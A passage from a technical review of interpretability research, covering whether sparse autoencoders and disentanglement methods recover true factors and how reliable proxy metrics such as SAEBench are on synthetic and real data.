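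Lewis Smith's essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) gives a more general argument. Smith accepts that networks represent some concepts as directions, but doubts that everything a network does consists of operations on such features. For example, a chess program may move its knights correctly without storing the rule anywhere, and the knowledge may exist only in the combined behavior of many parts of the program. Smith argues that some knowledge must work this way, because a stored rule would still need a mechanism to apply it. If so, even a complete catalogue of features would leave out part of what the network knows.

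Smith also warns against assuming that larger and larger dictionaries will get closer to the true factors. A large enough SAE could have one unit for every training example, which would explain nothing. Peng and colleagues' theorem avoids this problem by assuming an unlimited variety of inputs, but a real SAE trains on a finite set of inputs.

Some descriptions are still better than others under pragmatism. Temperature alone can't predict the voltage across the resistor. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) takes a middle position based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of real patterns. Roughly, a pattern is real if recognising it lets us predict a system more efficiently than listing every detail would. A rule of grammar could then be real in a language model even if no single circuit stores it. Several such patterns can exist at once, at different levels of detail. *Mechanistic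 Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) similarly notes that high-level and low-level descriptions of a network can serve different explanatory goals.

### What evidence would count

Disagreement between SAEs is only weak evidence against a definite set of features. Korznikov and colleagues' artificial activations contained such a set, and most of the SAE types they tested still failed to find it. Agreement is also weak evidence for a definite set, because methods that share a bias can find the same mixed units.

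Realism would gain more support if methods with different assumptions found the same units, and if changing those units had the predicted effects on inputs not used to find them. Two dictionaries whose units don't match would support pragmatism if they were equally sparse and accurate and predicted the effects of such changes equally well.

As another test, Smith suggests looking for a mechanism that clearly does something in the network but that nobody can describe in terms of separate directions. The weekday circle qualifies if each feature must be a single direction, but not if a feature can have two dimensions. Realists therefore need to define "feature" before the test so that they can't stretch the definition to fit any result.

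The two views also imply different explanations for a missing unit. Suppose an SAE has units for many breeds of dog but none for dogs in general. If the network has a definite feature for dogs, the SAE has missed it, and a larger or better-tuned SAE should find it. If the network has no such feature, the breed units together may describe how it represents dogs as well as a single dog unit would, and the mismatch comes only from the researcher's choice of label.

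## Does success on synthetic data carry over to real data?

Failure on clean synthetic data is a bad sign for a method, but success may depend on conditions that real data don't meet, such as the absence of noise. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* argues that only failure is truly informative.

An invented example shows how large this asymmetry can be. Suppose a method has a 30 per cent chance of working on a real dataset. Methods that work there pass an easy synthetic test 95 per cent of the time, and methods that don't work there pass it half the time. A failure then lowers the method's chance from 30 to 4 per cent, while a pass raises it only to 45 per cent.

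Both figures depend on the test. If the test shared most of the real data's difficulties, so that methods that don't work on the real data passed only 10 per cent of the time, a pass would raise the chance that a method works on the real data to 80 per cent. But an artificial test can also be harder than the real data. If working methods passed only 60 per cent of the time, and the others still passed half of the time, a failure would lower the chance only to 26 per cent.

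### A real experiment and its simulated twin

*Sanity Checking* tested three methods on data from a tunnel that contains a lamp, two rotating polarising filters, a camera and light sensors. The true factors are the brightness of the lamp's red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters. The researchers also built a simulator that produces images and sensor readings from the same five settings, but without noise.

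One method, Contrastive CRL, learns from sets of images in which the average of one factor has shifted. It had an MCC of 0.89 on the simulated images and 0.29 on the real ones. A network trained with labels could recover the settings from the real images, so the information was present in them. The main difference between the simulated and real images was noise, so the researchers concluded that the method is highly sensitive to it.

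The other two methods performed about the same on both versions. CITRIS learns from sequences labelled with the factor that someone changed at each step. Its average R² between each factor and the units assigned to it was 0.09 on real data and 0.12 on simulated data. CITRIS's earlier success on more complex rendered scenes therefore did not carry over even to another synthetic dataset. However, the earlier work used the true factors to select models, and *Sanity Checking* did not.

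The third method compares two sets of measurements of the same events and looks for the factors they share. It recovered the lamp's colours from the camera and the light sensors, even though different settings can give similar sensor readings, which violates an assumption of the method's theorem. It failed to recover the filter angles from the camera and the angle sensors, although the angle sensors meet that assumption and measure the angles almost perfectly. Data that meet a theorem's assumptions are therefore not always easier to learn from. The researchers suspect that the angles are harder to learn because they affect the images more subtly than the colours do.

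Some synthetic datasets are also difficult in ways that real data may not be. For example, dSprites contains symmetric shapes, and Korznikov and colleagues' artificial activations have strong interference. Failing a synthetic test is strong evidence against a method if another method has solved the same test and whatever made it hard also occurs in the real data.

### Recovery theorems that break under small violations

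Real data rarely meet a theorem's assumptions exactly. In *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024) asked which theorems still hold approximately when their assumptions are slightly wrong. They call a result brittle if even a tiny violation of its assumptions can make it useless.

Suppose a theorem identifies the factors as long as the mixing function g, which turns factors into observations, belongs to some class F. Without this restriction, the factors are not identifiable, so some function g′ outside F can produce the same data from scrambled factors. Suppose also that F can approximate any continuous invertible function as closely as we like. Then F contains functions almost identical to g′, which give the wrong factors but produce almost the same data as the real data. The theorem rules them out because the match is not perfect, but no finite dataset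 could rule them all out. Polynomials and piecewise linear functions, which include ReLU networks, are two such classes.

Buchholz and Schölkopf illustrate the problem with two Gaussian factors and a rotation whose angle depends on the distance from the origin. The rotation maps each circle around the origin onto itself, so the distribution stays exactly the same. But if the angle is 90 degrees times the distance, the first observed coordinate equals minus the second factor at distance 1 and minus the first factor at distance 2, so no linear map can undo the rotation.

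A piecewise linear function can approximate the twist closely and, by an existing theorem, is identifiable up to a linear map. Buchholz and Schölkopf generated data with such a function and trained a VAE on the data, starting from the correct encoder and decoder. Training moved the VAE away from the correct answer to a simple rotation or reflection of the data. The evidence for the twist in the data was too weak to overcome the VAE's bias toward simple functions.

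### When nearly right is good enough

This preference for simple functions would help if the true mixing were simple too. Buchholz and Schölkopf make this precise for mixing functions that are local isometries, meaning they preserve small distances. Equal small steps in any two factors must then change the observation by equal amounts and in perpendicular directions. If the factors are also independent and non-Gaussian, they are identifiable up to order and sign.

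They prove that this result is robust. The easier case is a mixing function that is almost linear,

x = Az + ηh(z),

where A is an invertible matrix, h is a nonlinear function and η is a small number. Linear ICA then has a solution ẑ with

MCC(ẑ, z) ≥ 1 − Cη²,

provided that η is small enough. The constant C depends on A, the number of factors and their distributions. Because the error grows with the square of η, a small nonlinearity does little harm. For example, if a unit equals its factor plus an uncorrelated error with a tenth of the factor's standard deviation, the correlation between them is 1/√1.01, or 0.995. With half the factor's standard deviation, it is still 0.89.

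The general case allows strongly nonlinear mixing functions, as long as they nearly preserve small distances. At each point, the mixing function stretches small steps by factors σ₁, …, σ_d in d perpendicular directions, and its distance from an isometry at that point is √(Σ(σᵢ − 1)²). If it stretches one direction by 1.1 and another by 0.9, the distance is 0.14. The total distortion, Θ, combines these distances over all values of the factors and includes the same measure for the inverse function.

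To recover the factors, we would choose the representation that distorts distances least among all those that could have produced the data. Buchholz and Schölkopf prove that this representation is a rotation of the true factors plus a shift and an error of at most a constant times Θ. Applying ICA then gives an MCC of at least 1 − C′Θ², where C′ is another constant.

Small distortions can't add up to a large twist. The proof uses a result from the theory of elastic materials, which implies roughly that a solid body can't be strongly bent overall if it is hardly stretched anywhere. The twisted Gaussian does not contradict this, because its distortions aren't small. Neighbouring circles slide past each other, and at distance 1 from the origin this stretches some small steps to about twice their length and shrinks others to about half.

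The theorem assumes that the factors are exactly independent, that their values fill a bounded, connected region, and that the distribution of the data is known perfectly. With a finite sample, brittleness can return, because a local isometry can approximate almost any surface by adding ever finer wrinkles. Buchholz and Schölkopf suggest that penalizing rapid changes in the function could prevent this. They also note that the least distorted representation is difficult to find in practice. Nobody can calculate Θ for real photographs, because it depends on the unknown factors.

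Simple images help show when the isometry assumption is reasonable. Nelson and colleagues, who combine an ordinary autoencoder with ICA, analyse a white square that moves sideways on a black background. A small step changes only the pixels along two edges of the square, and it changes the same number wherever the square is. The mapping from position to pixels therefore preserves distances up to a constant scale. If the square's size also varies, the same step changes more pixels when the square is larger, so the mapping is no longer an isometry. The deviation is limited if the range of sizes is limited.

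### Violations of other assumptions

Other theorems assume that different parts of an observation are independent once we know the factors. *Towards Identifiable Representations Under Misspecified Structure* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a chest X-ray as a counterexample. The factor of interest is the state of the patient's lung cancer, but how deeply the patient breathes in also affects many parts of the image, so those parts remain dependent even when we know the state of the cancer.

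Li and colleagues measure the size of this violation and distinguish two cases. If it is small compared with the differences that the factors make to the data, and some further conditions hold, recovery is exact up to a smooth invertible transformation of all the factors together. Otherwise, they bound the error by

ε ≤ (κP + κ̂P̂)/c.

P is an upper limit on the violation in the true process, and P̂ is the corresponding limit for the learned model. The numbers κ and κ̂ are at least 1 and describe how strongly errors grow in the calculation, while c describes how much the observations change when the factors do. With P = P̂ = 0.01, κ = κ̂ = 2 and c = 0.1, the limit on the error is 0.4, so even a small violation can leave a weak guarantee.

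This approximate guarantee is also weaker than Buchholz and Schölkopf's because it allows any smooth invertible transformation of the factors, so units that mix position and size would satisfy it. Li and colleagues prove that individual factors are recoverable only in the exact case, and only if each factor also affects a distinctive set of observed variables. Their method outscored the alternatives in both cases, but each test used synthetic data built to match the case.

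An assumption may also hold for some factors and fail for others. Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, show that part of the result can still hold when class labels are available. Suppose pictures of sharks involve the concepts "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", while pictures of turtles involve "shell" and "ocean". Under some technical conditions, comparing the two classes separates "predator" and "sleek body" from "shell" and "ocean". Separating "predator" from "sleek body" would take another class that has only one of them. Class labels are common in real datasets, so a failure on unlabelled synthetic images is weak evidence about methods that use them.

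### The same scene in simulation and in photographs

Experiments can show how much these violations matter. Gondal, Wüthrich and colleagues, in *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (2019), built a platform on which a robotic arm moves a printed object in front of three cameras. Their dataset, MPI3D, has seven factors: the object's colour (6 values), shape (6) and size (2), the camera height (3), the background colour (3) and the angles of the arm's two joints (40 each). It contains one photograph of every combination, or 1,036,800 in all. Two simulated versions show the same combinations, one as a simple rendering and the other almost indistinguishable from the photographs by eye.

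Gondal and colleagues trained the six methods from the 12,000-model study on each version, with five settings and three seeds, for 270 models in total. Encoders trained on either simulation had low disentanglement scores when applied to the photographs. Even differences that people can hardly see were enough to lower the scores.

Choosing a method and its settings in simulation worked better. Gondal and colleagues took the method and settings that did best in a simulation, used them to train a model on the photographs, and compared it with a randomly chosen model. It did better than the random model 72 per cent of the time when the choice came from the realistic simulation, and 78 per cent when it came from the simple one. Realism therefore wasn't necessary for making a useful choice, though with only three seeds, the gap between these figures is weak evidence that simpler simulations are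 better.

In the 12,000-model study, settings chosen on one dataset beat a random choice on another only 55 to 59 per cent of the time. The study designs differ, but the comparison suggests that settings carry over better between datasets that have the same factors. This helps little with most real data, because building a matching simulation requires knowing the factors.

### Moving a trained encoder to photographs

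Dapueto, Noceti and Odone, in *Transferring disentangled representations* (2024), tested encoders on images less similar to the training data. They trained 20 VAEs on each source dataset and applied them to a different target dataset. The VAEs were trained on pairs of images that differed in a single factor, which gives the network more help than unlabelled images do.

The researchers then used a classifier to predict each factor's value, once from all the units and once from only the best one. Good predictions from all the units show that they contain information about the factor, and if the best unit alone does nearly as well, it carries most of that information. The photographs came from two collections. Coil shows 100 objects on a turntable against a black background, and the researchers added rotated and rescaled copies. RGB-D shows household objects with unlabelled backgrounds and lighting.

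| Source and target | Accuracy, all units | Accuracy, best unit | DCI disentanglement | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites to coloured dSprites | 68% | 58% | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| dSprites to noisy dSprites | 30% | 26% | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| coloured dSprites to 3D Shapes | 55% | 40% | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| coloured dSprites to Coil | 25% | 15% | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| coloured dSprites to RGB-D | 50% | 29% | 0.08 | 0.02 |
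| Coil to RGB-D | 48% | 28% | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The accuracies depend on how many values each factor has, so they are not comparable between targets. Within each row, the gap in accuracy between all the units together and the best single unit shows how spread out the information is. On the RGB-D photographs, all the units together identified which of 51 categories an object belonged to with 86 per cent accuracy, while the best single unit reached 37 per cent. Dapueto and colleagues conclude that the information about the factors usually carries over to photographs, but its separation into units carries over less well. Size was a partial exception, since on Coil the best unit predicted it with 33 per cent accuracy, against 39 per cent for all the units.

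Dapueto and colleagues also continued the training on unlabelled images from the target dataset. On Coil, this raised the accuracy of predicting an object's identity from all the units from 23 to 44 per cent, but accuracy from the best single unit stayed at about 13 per cent. The network had encoded more information about identity without concentrating it in one unit. On the RGB-D photographs, the extra training lowered the DCI score from 0.08 to 0.06, which contradicts the researchers' claim that it never does harm.

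Dapueto and colleagues could measure these losses because their photographs had labels for at least some factors. *Disentangled representations of microscopy images* (2025) moved an encoder from a textured version of dSprites to microscope images with no factor labels, so the researchers could calculate disentanglement scores only on the synthetic images, before and after the extra training. Those scores can show that the encoder still separates the synthetic factors, but not that its units match anything in the microscope images.

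### Training on real data from the start

A method can do best on synthetic data and still lose to another on photographs, even when it is trained separately on each dataset. Nelson and colleagues trained their combination of an autoencoder and ICA this way on four image datasets. They measured modularity, the extent to which each unit encodes only one factor. The method scored 0.79 on 3D Shapes, 0.71 and 0.64 on two sets of rendered rooms, and 0.44 on the MPI3D photographs. It had or tied for the highest modularity on all three synthetic datasets, but an older VAE method scored 0.51 on the photographs. A user who relied on the synthetic results to choose a method for the photographs would have chosen the wrong one.

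This comparison did not include the simulated versions of MPI3D, so the use of real photographs may not explain the poor result. The robotic arm may be difficult in any version. When the arm is stretched out sideways, turning its base moves the object a long way, but when the arm points straight up, the same turn only spins the object. The effect of one joint therefore depends on the position of the other, which is far from the isometry the theorem assumes.

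The same method did help with real microscope images of cells. Nelson and colleagues trained classifiers on a large existing network's representation to detect whether a particular gene had been altered, then tested them on batches of cells left out of training. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. For the gene MTOR, the AUROC was 0.663 with the original units, 0.690 after transforming them to be uncorrelated with equal variance, and 0.705 after ICA. Replacing ICA with a random rotation, which preserves the same information, gave 0.679. The axes that ICA found were more useful than random ones, but the gain is small and doesn't show that the axes match biological factors.

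Barami and colleagues compared six methods on six sequence datasets. Their own method scored 0.95 and 0.96 on the two easiest synthetic video datasets, 0.83 and 0.71 on two moving versions of dSprites, 0.55 on synthetic music and 0.42 on real air-quality measurements. It scored higher than every other method on 3D Shapes and the other synthetic videos, but tied with a plain VAE and a β-VAE on the air-quality data.

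These scores exaggerate the gap between synthetic and real data. The video scores average up to ten measures, including some on which most methods score about 0.9 or higher. The air quality scores include only the three DCI scores, which tend to be lower. Synthetic data can also be nearly as hard as real data, as the synthetic music shows.

Barami and colleagues then trained their method on real videos of people talking. When they tried to change only a person's apparent sex, the change was partly visible, but the picture was blurred and the background changed too. They attribute these problems to the autoencoder design that all six methods share, which tends to lose either picture quality or disentanglement.

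### Which differences did the most damage?

The clearest evidence concerns noise, because two experiments changed little else. In the light tunnel, noise was the main difference between a test with an MCC of 0.89 and one with an MCC of 0.29. In Dapueto and colleagues' tests, encoders trained on dSprites identified which of 32 horizontal positions a shape was in with 76 per cent accuracy when the shapes had new colours, but with only 18 per cent accuracy when the background was random noise. Further training on the noisy images raised this to only 46 per cent. Both results concern particular methods, and the two light-tunnel methods that failed without noise already scored too low for noise to make them much worse.

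Disentanglement also got much worse when the content of the images changed a lot, whether or not the new images were real. In Dapueto and colleagues' table, most of the fall in the DCI score had already happened between two synthetic datasets, dSprites and 3D Shapes. Encoders trained on real photographs from Coil did no better on RGB-D than those trained on coloured dSprites. How similar the new images are to the training images therefore matters more than whether either set is real or synthetic.

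Factors missing from the training data explain part of this difference. Flat shapes don't show how an object looks from another side, and encoders trained on them did no better than chance at identifying the viewing angle of objects in Coil. But encoders trained on Coil, where this angle varies, also did no better than chance on RGB-D, so missing factors can't be the whole explanation. Dapueto and colleagues also attribute the poor separation on RGB-D to unlabelled factors, such as lighting. That is plausible, but RGB-D differs from Coil in too many other ways to be sure.

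None of these experiments measured the effect of correlations between factors. MPI3D contains every combination of its factors, and the light tunnel used the same dependent factors in both versions. Träuble and colleagues found that strong correlations led to mixed units even in synthetic images, so correlations in photographs taken outside a laboratory may cause losses that these experiments did not detect.

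## What can stand in for the true factors on real data?

The experiments with photographs could measure disentanglement only because someone had set or recorded the factors. Most real data, including the activations of language models, lack such records, so researchers need substitutes. These include networks whose internal variables are partly known, human labels, and scores that need no labels.

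### Networks with partly known internals

Researchers can work out the position in a board game from the moves, which gives them something close to a list of true factors. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used two small language models, one trained on 16 million chess games and the other on 20 million randomly generated games of Othello. The training data contained only lists of moves, but the chess model predicts a legal move 99.8 per cent of the time and linear probes can read the position from its activations, so it evidently keeps track of the board.

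The researchers trained more than 500 SAEs on each model and compared the units with simple facts such as "there is a knight on f3". Chess has 12 kinds of piece and 64 squares, which gives 768 such facts. Coverage is the F1 score of the best unit for each fact, averaged over the facts. Board reconstruction uses 1,000 games to find units that are right at least 95 per cent of the time when they signal a fact, then uses these units together to rebuild the positions in 1,000 other games.

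| | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes trained with labels | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The top and bottom rows are reference points for the other scores. In chess, the best SAEs close 87 per cent of the gap between the random network and the probes on reconstruction, but only 43 per cent on coverage. Together, the units contain most of the information about the position, but individual facts seldom have their own unit. For example, a unit that fires only for a common arrangement of pieces reliably indicates every piece in it, but misses those pieces whenever the full arrangement is absent.

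Low coverage may also reflect the choice of facts. The SAE units tend to represent the board from the viewpoint of the player to move, as in "my king is pinned", rather than by colour. Karvonen and colleagues therefore used only positions in which White was about to move, where the two descriptions coincide. Otherwise, they could have marked good units as wrong.

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to carry out known algorithms in known parts of the network. Most of the algorithms came from Tracr, a tool that converts a program directly into a transformer's weights. The researchers used Tracr's networks only as templates because they are unrealistic: most of their weights are zero and none of their features overlap.

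During training, the new network processes one input while a component's activations come from a different input. If the component is supposed to hold a variable of the program, the output must change as the program's output would if that variable changed. If the component has no role in the program, the output must stay the same. An earlier training method lacked this second rule, and components outside the intended algorithm ended up affecting the answer.

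On 16 of these networks, ACDC, a method for locating algorithms, clearly outperformed subnetwork probing, although an earlier comparison had found little difference between the two. Gupta and colleagues did not test SAEs, because each network performs only one task and has too few features for superposition. They argue that a method that fails on these networks won't work on large models either. But subnetwork probing relies on gradients, which were very small in these networks, possibly because of the special training, so its poor result may not carry over to ordinary networks.

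### Labels, explanations and edits

On ordinary language models, researchers use proxy metrics in place of a comparison with the true factors. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) assembled eight of these metrics into a standard suite, *SAEBench*, and used it to evaluate more than 200 SAEs.

Sparse probing relies on human labels. For example, given short biographies labelled by profession, it finds the k units whose average activation differs most between doctors' biographies and the others. It then trains a classifier on those units alone and reports the accuracy on new texts. If a single unit is enough to classify the texts accurately, the SAE has isolated something close to the labelled concept. The original version uses five datasets, and a later version, sae-probes, uses 113.

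Automated explanation needs no labels. A language model reads passages that activate a unit and describes what they have in common. A model then uses the description to predict which other passages will activate the unit, and the score is the accuracy of these predictions.

RAVEL tests whether units allow precise edits. The researcher replaces some of the unit activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", and checks whether the model now gives Japan as Paris's country but still gives French as its language. The score averages how often the intended attribute changes and how often the other attributes stay the same. An edit that changes nothing therefore scores about 0.5, as does one that changes every attribute to Tokyo's.

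Two other metrics measure the effect of switching units off. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased examples, such as a set in which all the professors are men and all the nurses are women. The researcher sets the units most associated with gender to zero and measures how much this improves the classifier's accuracy on unbiased examples. For targeted probe perturbation (TPP), the researcher trains a classifier for each of several classes and switches off the units that matter most for one class. The score is the drop in accuracy for that class's classifier minus the average drop for the others.

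Matryoshka SAEs scored best on five of the eight metrics at typical sparsity levels, although they reconstruct activations slightly less well than other types of SAE. Their scores are a reason to prefer them only if the metrics measure what they are meant to.

### Scores that use no labels

For VAEs, *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (2019) introduced unsupervised disentanglement ranking (UDR). The researcher trains several copies of a model with the same settings but different seeds, then compares the units of each pair. A copy's score is its median similarity to the others. The paper reports that UDR worked reliably on 5,400 models and three datasets. Unlike a comparison with a fixed list of factors, UDR also allows for any of several equally valid lists.

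*Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time* (2020) explains that UDR assumes disentangled models resemble one another, apart from the order and sign of their units, and entangled models differ. Neither assumption always holds, since principal component analysis can mix factors the same way on every run and narrow SAEs can find different true features on each run. Agreement between runs can still help in choosing settings. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* chose them using the median MCC between runs, which usually rose and fell with the MCC against the known factors.

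Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026), in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, vary one unit at a time and record how much each variable in the decoder's output changes. They then match the units across runs and summarise in one number how cleanly the units affect different variables. This index agreed well with scores based on true factors. But separate factors can affect the same observed variables. Position and size both change the pixels around a shape's edge, so even perfect units for them would have overlapping effects.

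### How noisy are the proxy metrics?

Chanin's audit covers six metrics from SAEBench, counting the two versions of sparse probing separately. To measure noise, Chanin ran each metric five times with different seeds on the same public SAE, which has about 65,000 units and was trained on Google's language model Gemma-2-2B. The SAE did not change, so any spread in the scores came from the metric. If the standard deviation is s, then two SAEs with one score each must differ by at least

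2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.9s

for the difference to be reliable at the 95 per cent level. The factor √2 accounts for noise in both scores. The 2.78 comes from the t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which allows for the fact that five runs give only a rough estimate of s.

| Metric | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 units | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
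| Sparse probing, 5 units | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Sparse probing, 1 unit | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Automated explanation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| SCR, 10 units removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 units removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 units removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score itself. An SAE that scores 0.094 is reliably different only from SAEs that score below about 0.01 or above about 0.18.

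Averaging several runs of the metric lowers the threshold. Chanin states thresholds of about 1.6s for three runs per SAE and 1.0s for five. But the formula in the same appendix, t × s × √(2/S) for S runs, gives about 2.3s and 1.5s, so differences that exceed the stated thresholds may still be noise.

### Do they track recovery?

A metric can give consistent results and still measure the wrong thing. Chanin therefore trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench's artificial activations, using five architectures at seven levels of sparsity, and checked whether SAEs with a higher MCC against the planted features also scored higher on the proxy metrics. The planted features served as the labels. Chanin could not include automated explanation, which needs text, or RAVEL, which needs a language model to edit.

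| Metric | Rank correlation with MCC |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing for single features, 16 units | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing for combinations of features, 16 units | 0.87 |
| TPP, 10 units removed | −0.03 |
| TPP, 500 units removed | 0.60 |
| SCR, 10 units removed | 0.65 |
| SCR, 100 units removed | −0.15 |
| SCR, 500 units removed | −0.64 |

The combinations, such as "feature 17 and feature 1,098 are both active", imitate human concepts that don't correspond to a single feature. Sparse probing tracked recovery best, but its accuracy saturated. For single features, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99, although their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so the metric doesn't separate good SAEs from better ones on these tasks.

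SCR failed a more basic test, in which Chanin scored the ideal SAE described earlier, a perfect dictionary of the 4,096 most common features. Even at the standard setting of ten removed units, SCR ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. This may be because SCR removes the same number of units from every SAE. A perfect dictionary represents the unwanted feature with one unit, so the other nine removals affect features that the classifier may need. A trained SAE may spread the unwanted feature over several units, so more of the removals are useful. This would also explain why SCR gets worse as more units are removed.

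At the standard setting, TPP was unrelated to recovery when the tested features were among the 4,096 most common. When they were rarer features that the SAEs were not expected to represent, TPP had a correlation of 0.42 with recovery, though a good metric should show none.

Chanin repeated the test on three variants of the artificial data, and SCR's correlation with recovery ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. This suggests that SCR depends on details of the data, but each variant involved only five trained SAEs and one set of tasks, so each correlation is imprecise.

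### Can they tell SAEs apart?

Chanin trained four very different SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and scored them at 28 points during training. TPP fell during training for all four with 50 or more units removed, and SCR fell for two of them with ten removed. Chanin takes this as a clear sign that the metrics are faulty. The falling scores alone only suggest a fault, because training lowers the loss and a lower loss doesn't guarantee better features. But both metrics also did badly on planted features, where the quality of each SAE was known.

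For each metric, Chanin divided the spread between the four SAEs' average scores by the typical fluctuation from one checkpoint to the next. The ratio was about 14 for reconstruction error, 5 to 7 for sae-probes, 2.6 for RAVEL and 1.8 for automated explanation. When the ratio is near 1, using a single checkpoint to pick the better SAE is little more reliable than guessing.

Researchers usually compare SAEs that are much more alike. Chanin therefore trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE, with three seeds each, and split the variance of each score into three parts. The versions differed only in how many nested dictionaries each training step used.

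| Score | Version | Training seed | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| sae-probes, 1 unit | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| RAVEL | 25% | 26% | 49% |
| Automated explanation | 16% | 11% | 72% |
| SCR, 10 units removed | 9% | 45% | 46% |
| Sparse probing, 1 unit | 5% | 71% | 24% |

Only seven of the 34 scores had a version share above 20 per cent, a level that pure noise would exceed less than once in 1,000 trials. The seven were RAVEL, two versions of sae-probes, and four basic measures such as reconstruction error.

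A low share doesn't prove that a metric is bad. On a language model, nobody knows whether the four versions recover features equally well, and if they do, a perfect metric should show no difference between them. For nine of the 34 scores, the best version was different for each of the three seeds. Random choices would produce this result for about 13 scores, and Chanin does not treat it as separate evidence.

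Chanin recommends avoiding SCR and TPP and finds sae-probes the most reliable. Users can trust these metrics to distinguish between very different SAEs, but should be sceptical of small improvements based on one training run.

### What does a random baseline score?

A score also needs a lower reference point. To get one, Chanin ran a shortened version of the tests on a smaller public SAE and on two damaged versions of it. One kept the encoder but shuffled the dictionary directions among the units. The other had random weights and about the same number of active units.

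| Metric | Trained SAE | Shuffled directions | Random SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 units | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, 5 units | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated explanation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 units removed | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 units removed | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Probing and explanation scores use only the encoder's output, so they don't change when the directions are shuffled and can't show whether a direction is right. The random SAE's probing accuracy of about 0.74 could also be mistaken for a modest success if nobody had measured the baseline.

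Another kind of baseline trains the SAE as usual, but on a language model with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs trained on Pythia, a family of open language models, with SAEs trained on copies with random weights. The explanation scores were similar in many settings, especially for the larger models, and fell to about chance only when each occurrence of a word received a new random vector.

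The explanations for the random networks can be correct. A random network produces similar activations each time it reads the same word, so an SAE can learn a unit that "fires on this word" accurately describes. Heap and colleagues found that units from random networks mostly fired on one or a few tokens (words or parts of words), while units from later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range. A high score therefore shows that someone can describe the unit, but not that the network learned anything.

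The random board-game networks scored much lower than the trained ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that this is because useful concepts in chess need not be rare, whereas in text a rare word usually has a specific meaning, so sparse patterns already match concepts. A metric that distinguishes random networks from trained ones in chess may therefore fail to do so in language.

A test of how units change a language model's output may be harder to pass. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) also scores explanations of these changes. It found that random features had uninterpretable effects, even in late layers.

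### Partly random SAEs

Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real activations with some parts held at or near random values. In the frozen-decoder version, the decoder directions are random and fixed, and only the encoder learns when to use them. In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder weights are random and fixed, so training can adjust only the thresholds and the decoder directions. In the softly frozen decoder version, the decoder directions start random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

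In the paper's headline comparison, these baselines score close to fully trained SAEs: 0.87 against 0.90 for automated explanation, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing with RAVEL. But these figures don't all come from the same baseline. The next table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds.

| | Variance explained | Probing, 1 unit | Probing, 5 units | Editing |
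|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Softly frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder nearly matches the trained SAE on probing, but its editing score is close to 0.5, the score for an edit with no effect. The softly frozen decoder matches the trained SAE on editing but falls well behind on probing with five units. Across two language models and several settings, fully trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three seeds, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the SAEs are equally good. In one of the two Gemma layers and in the Llama model, every SAE had an editing score between 0.48 and 0.54, so the editing test could hardly have shown a difference between them.

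The probing and explanation metrics depend only on the encoder, and both frozen-decoder baselines let the encoder train freely, so the relevant baseline is the frozen encoder. It did clearly worse. Its probing accuracy with one unit was 0.64, and only about 30 per cent of its units had an explanation score above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90.

The softly frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction at the limit has the form

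v = 0.8r + 0.6u,

where r is its random starting direction and u is any direction perpendicular to r, which training can choose. In the 2,304 dimensions of these activations, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with a given feature. By choosing u to point towards the feature, training can raise this to about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a softly frozen direction has almost no chance of coming within a cosine of 0.8 of an arbitrary feature. That is correct, but a direction with a cosine of 0.6 has still learned a great deal about the feature.

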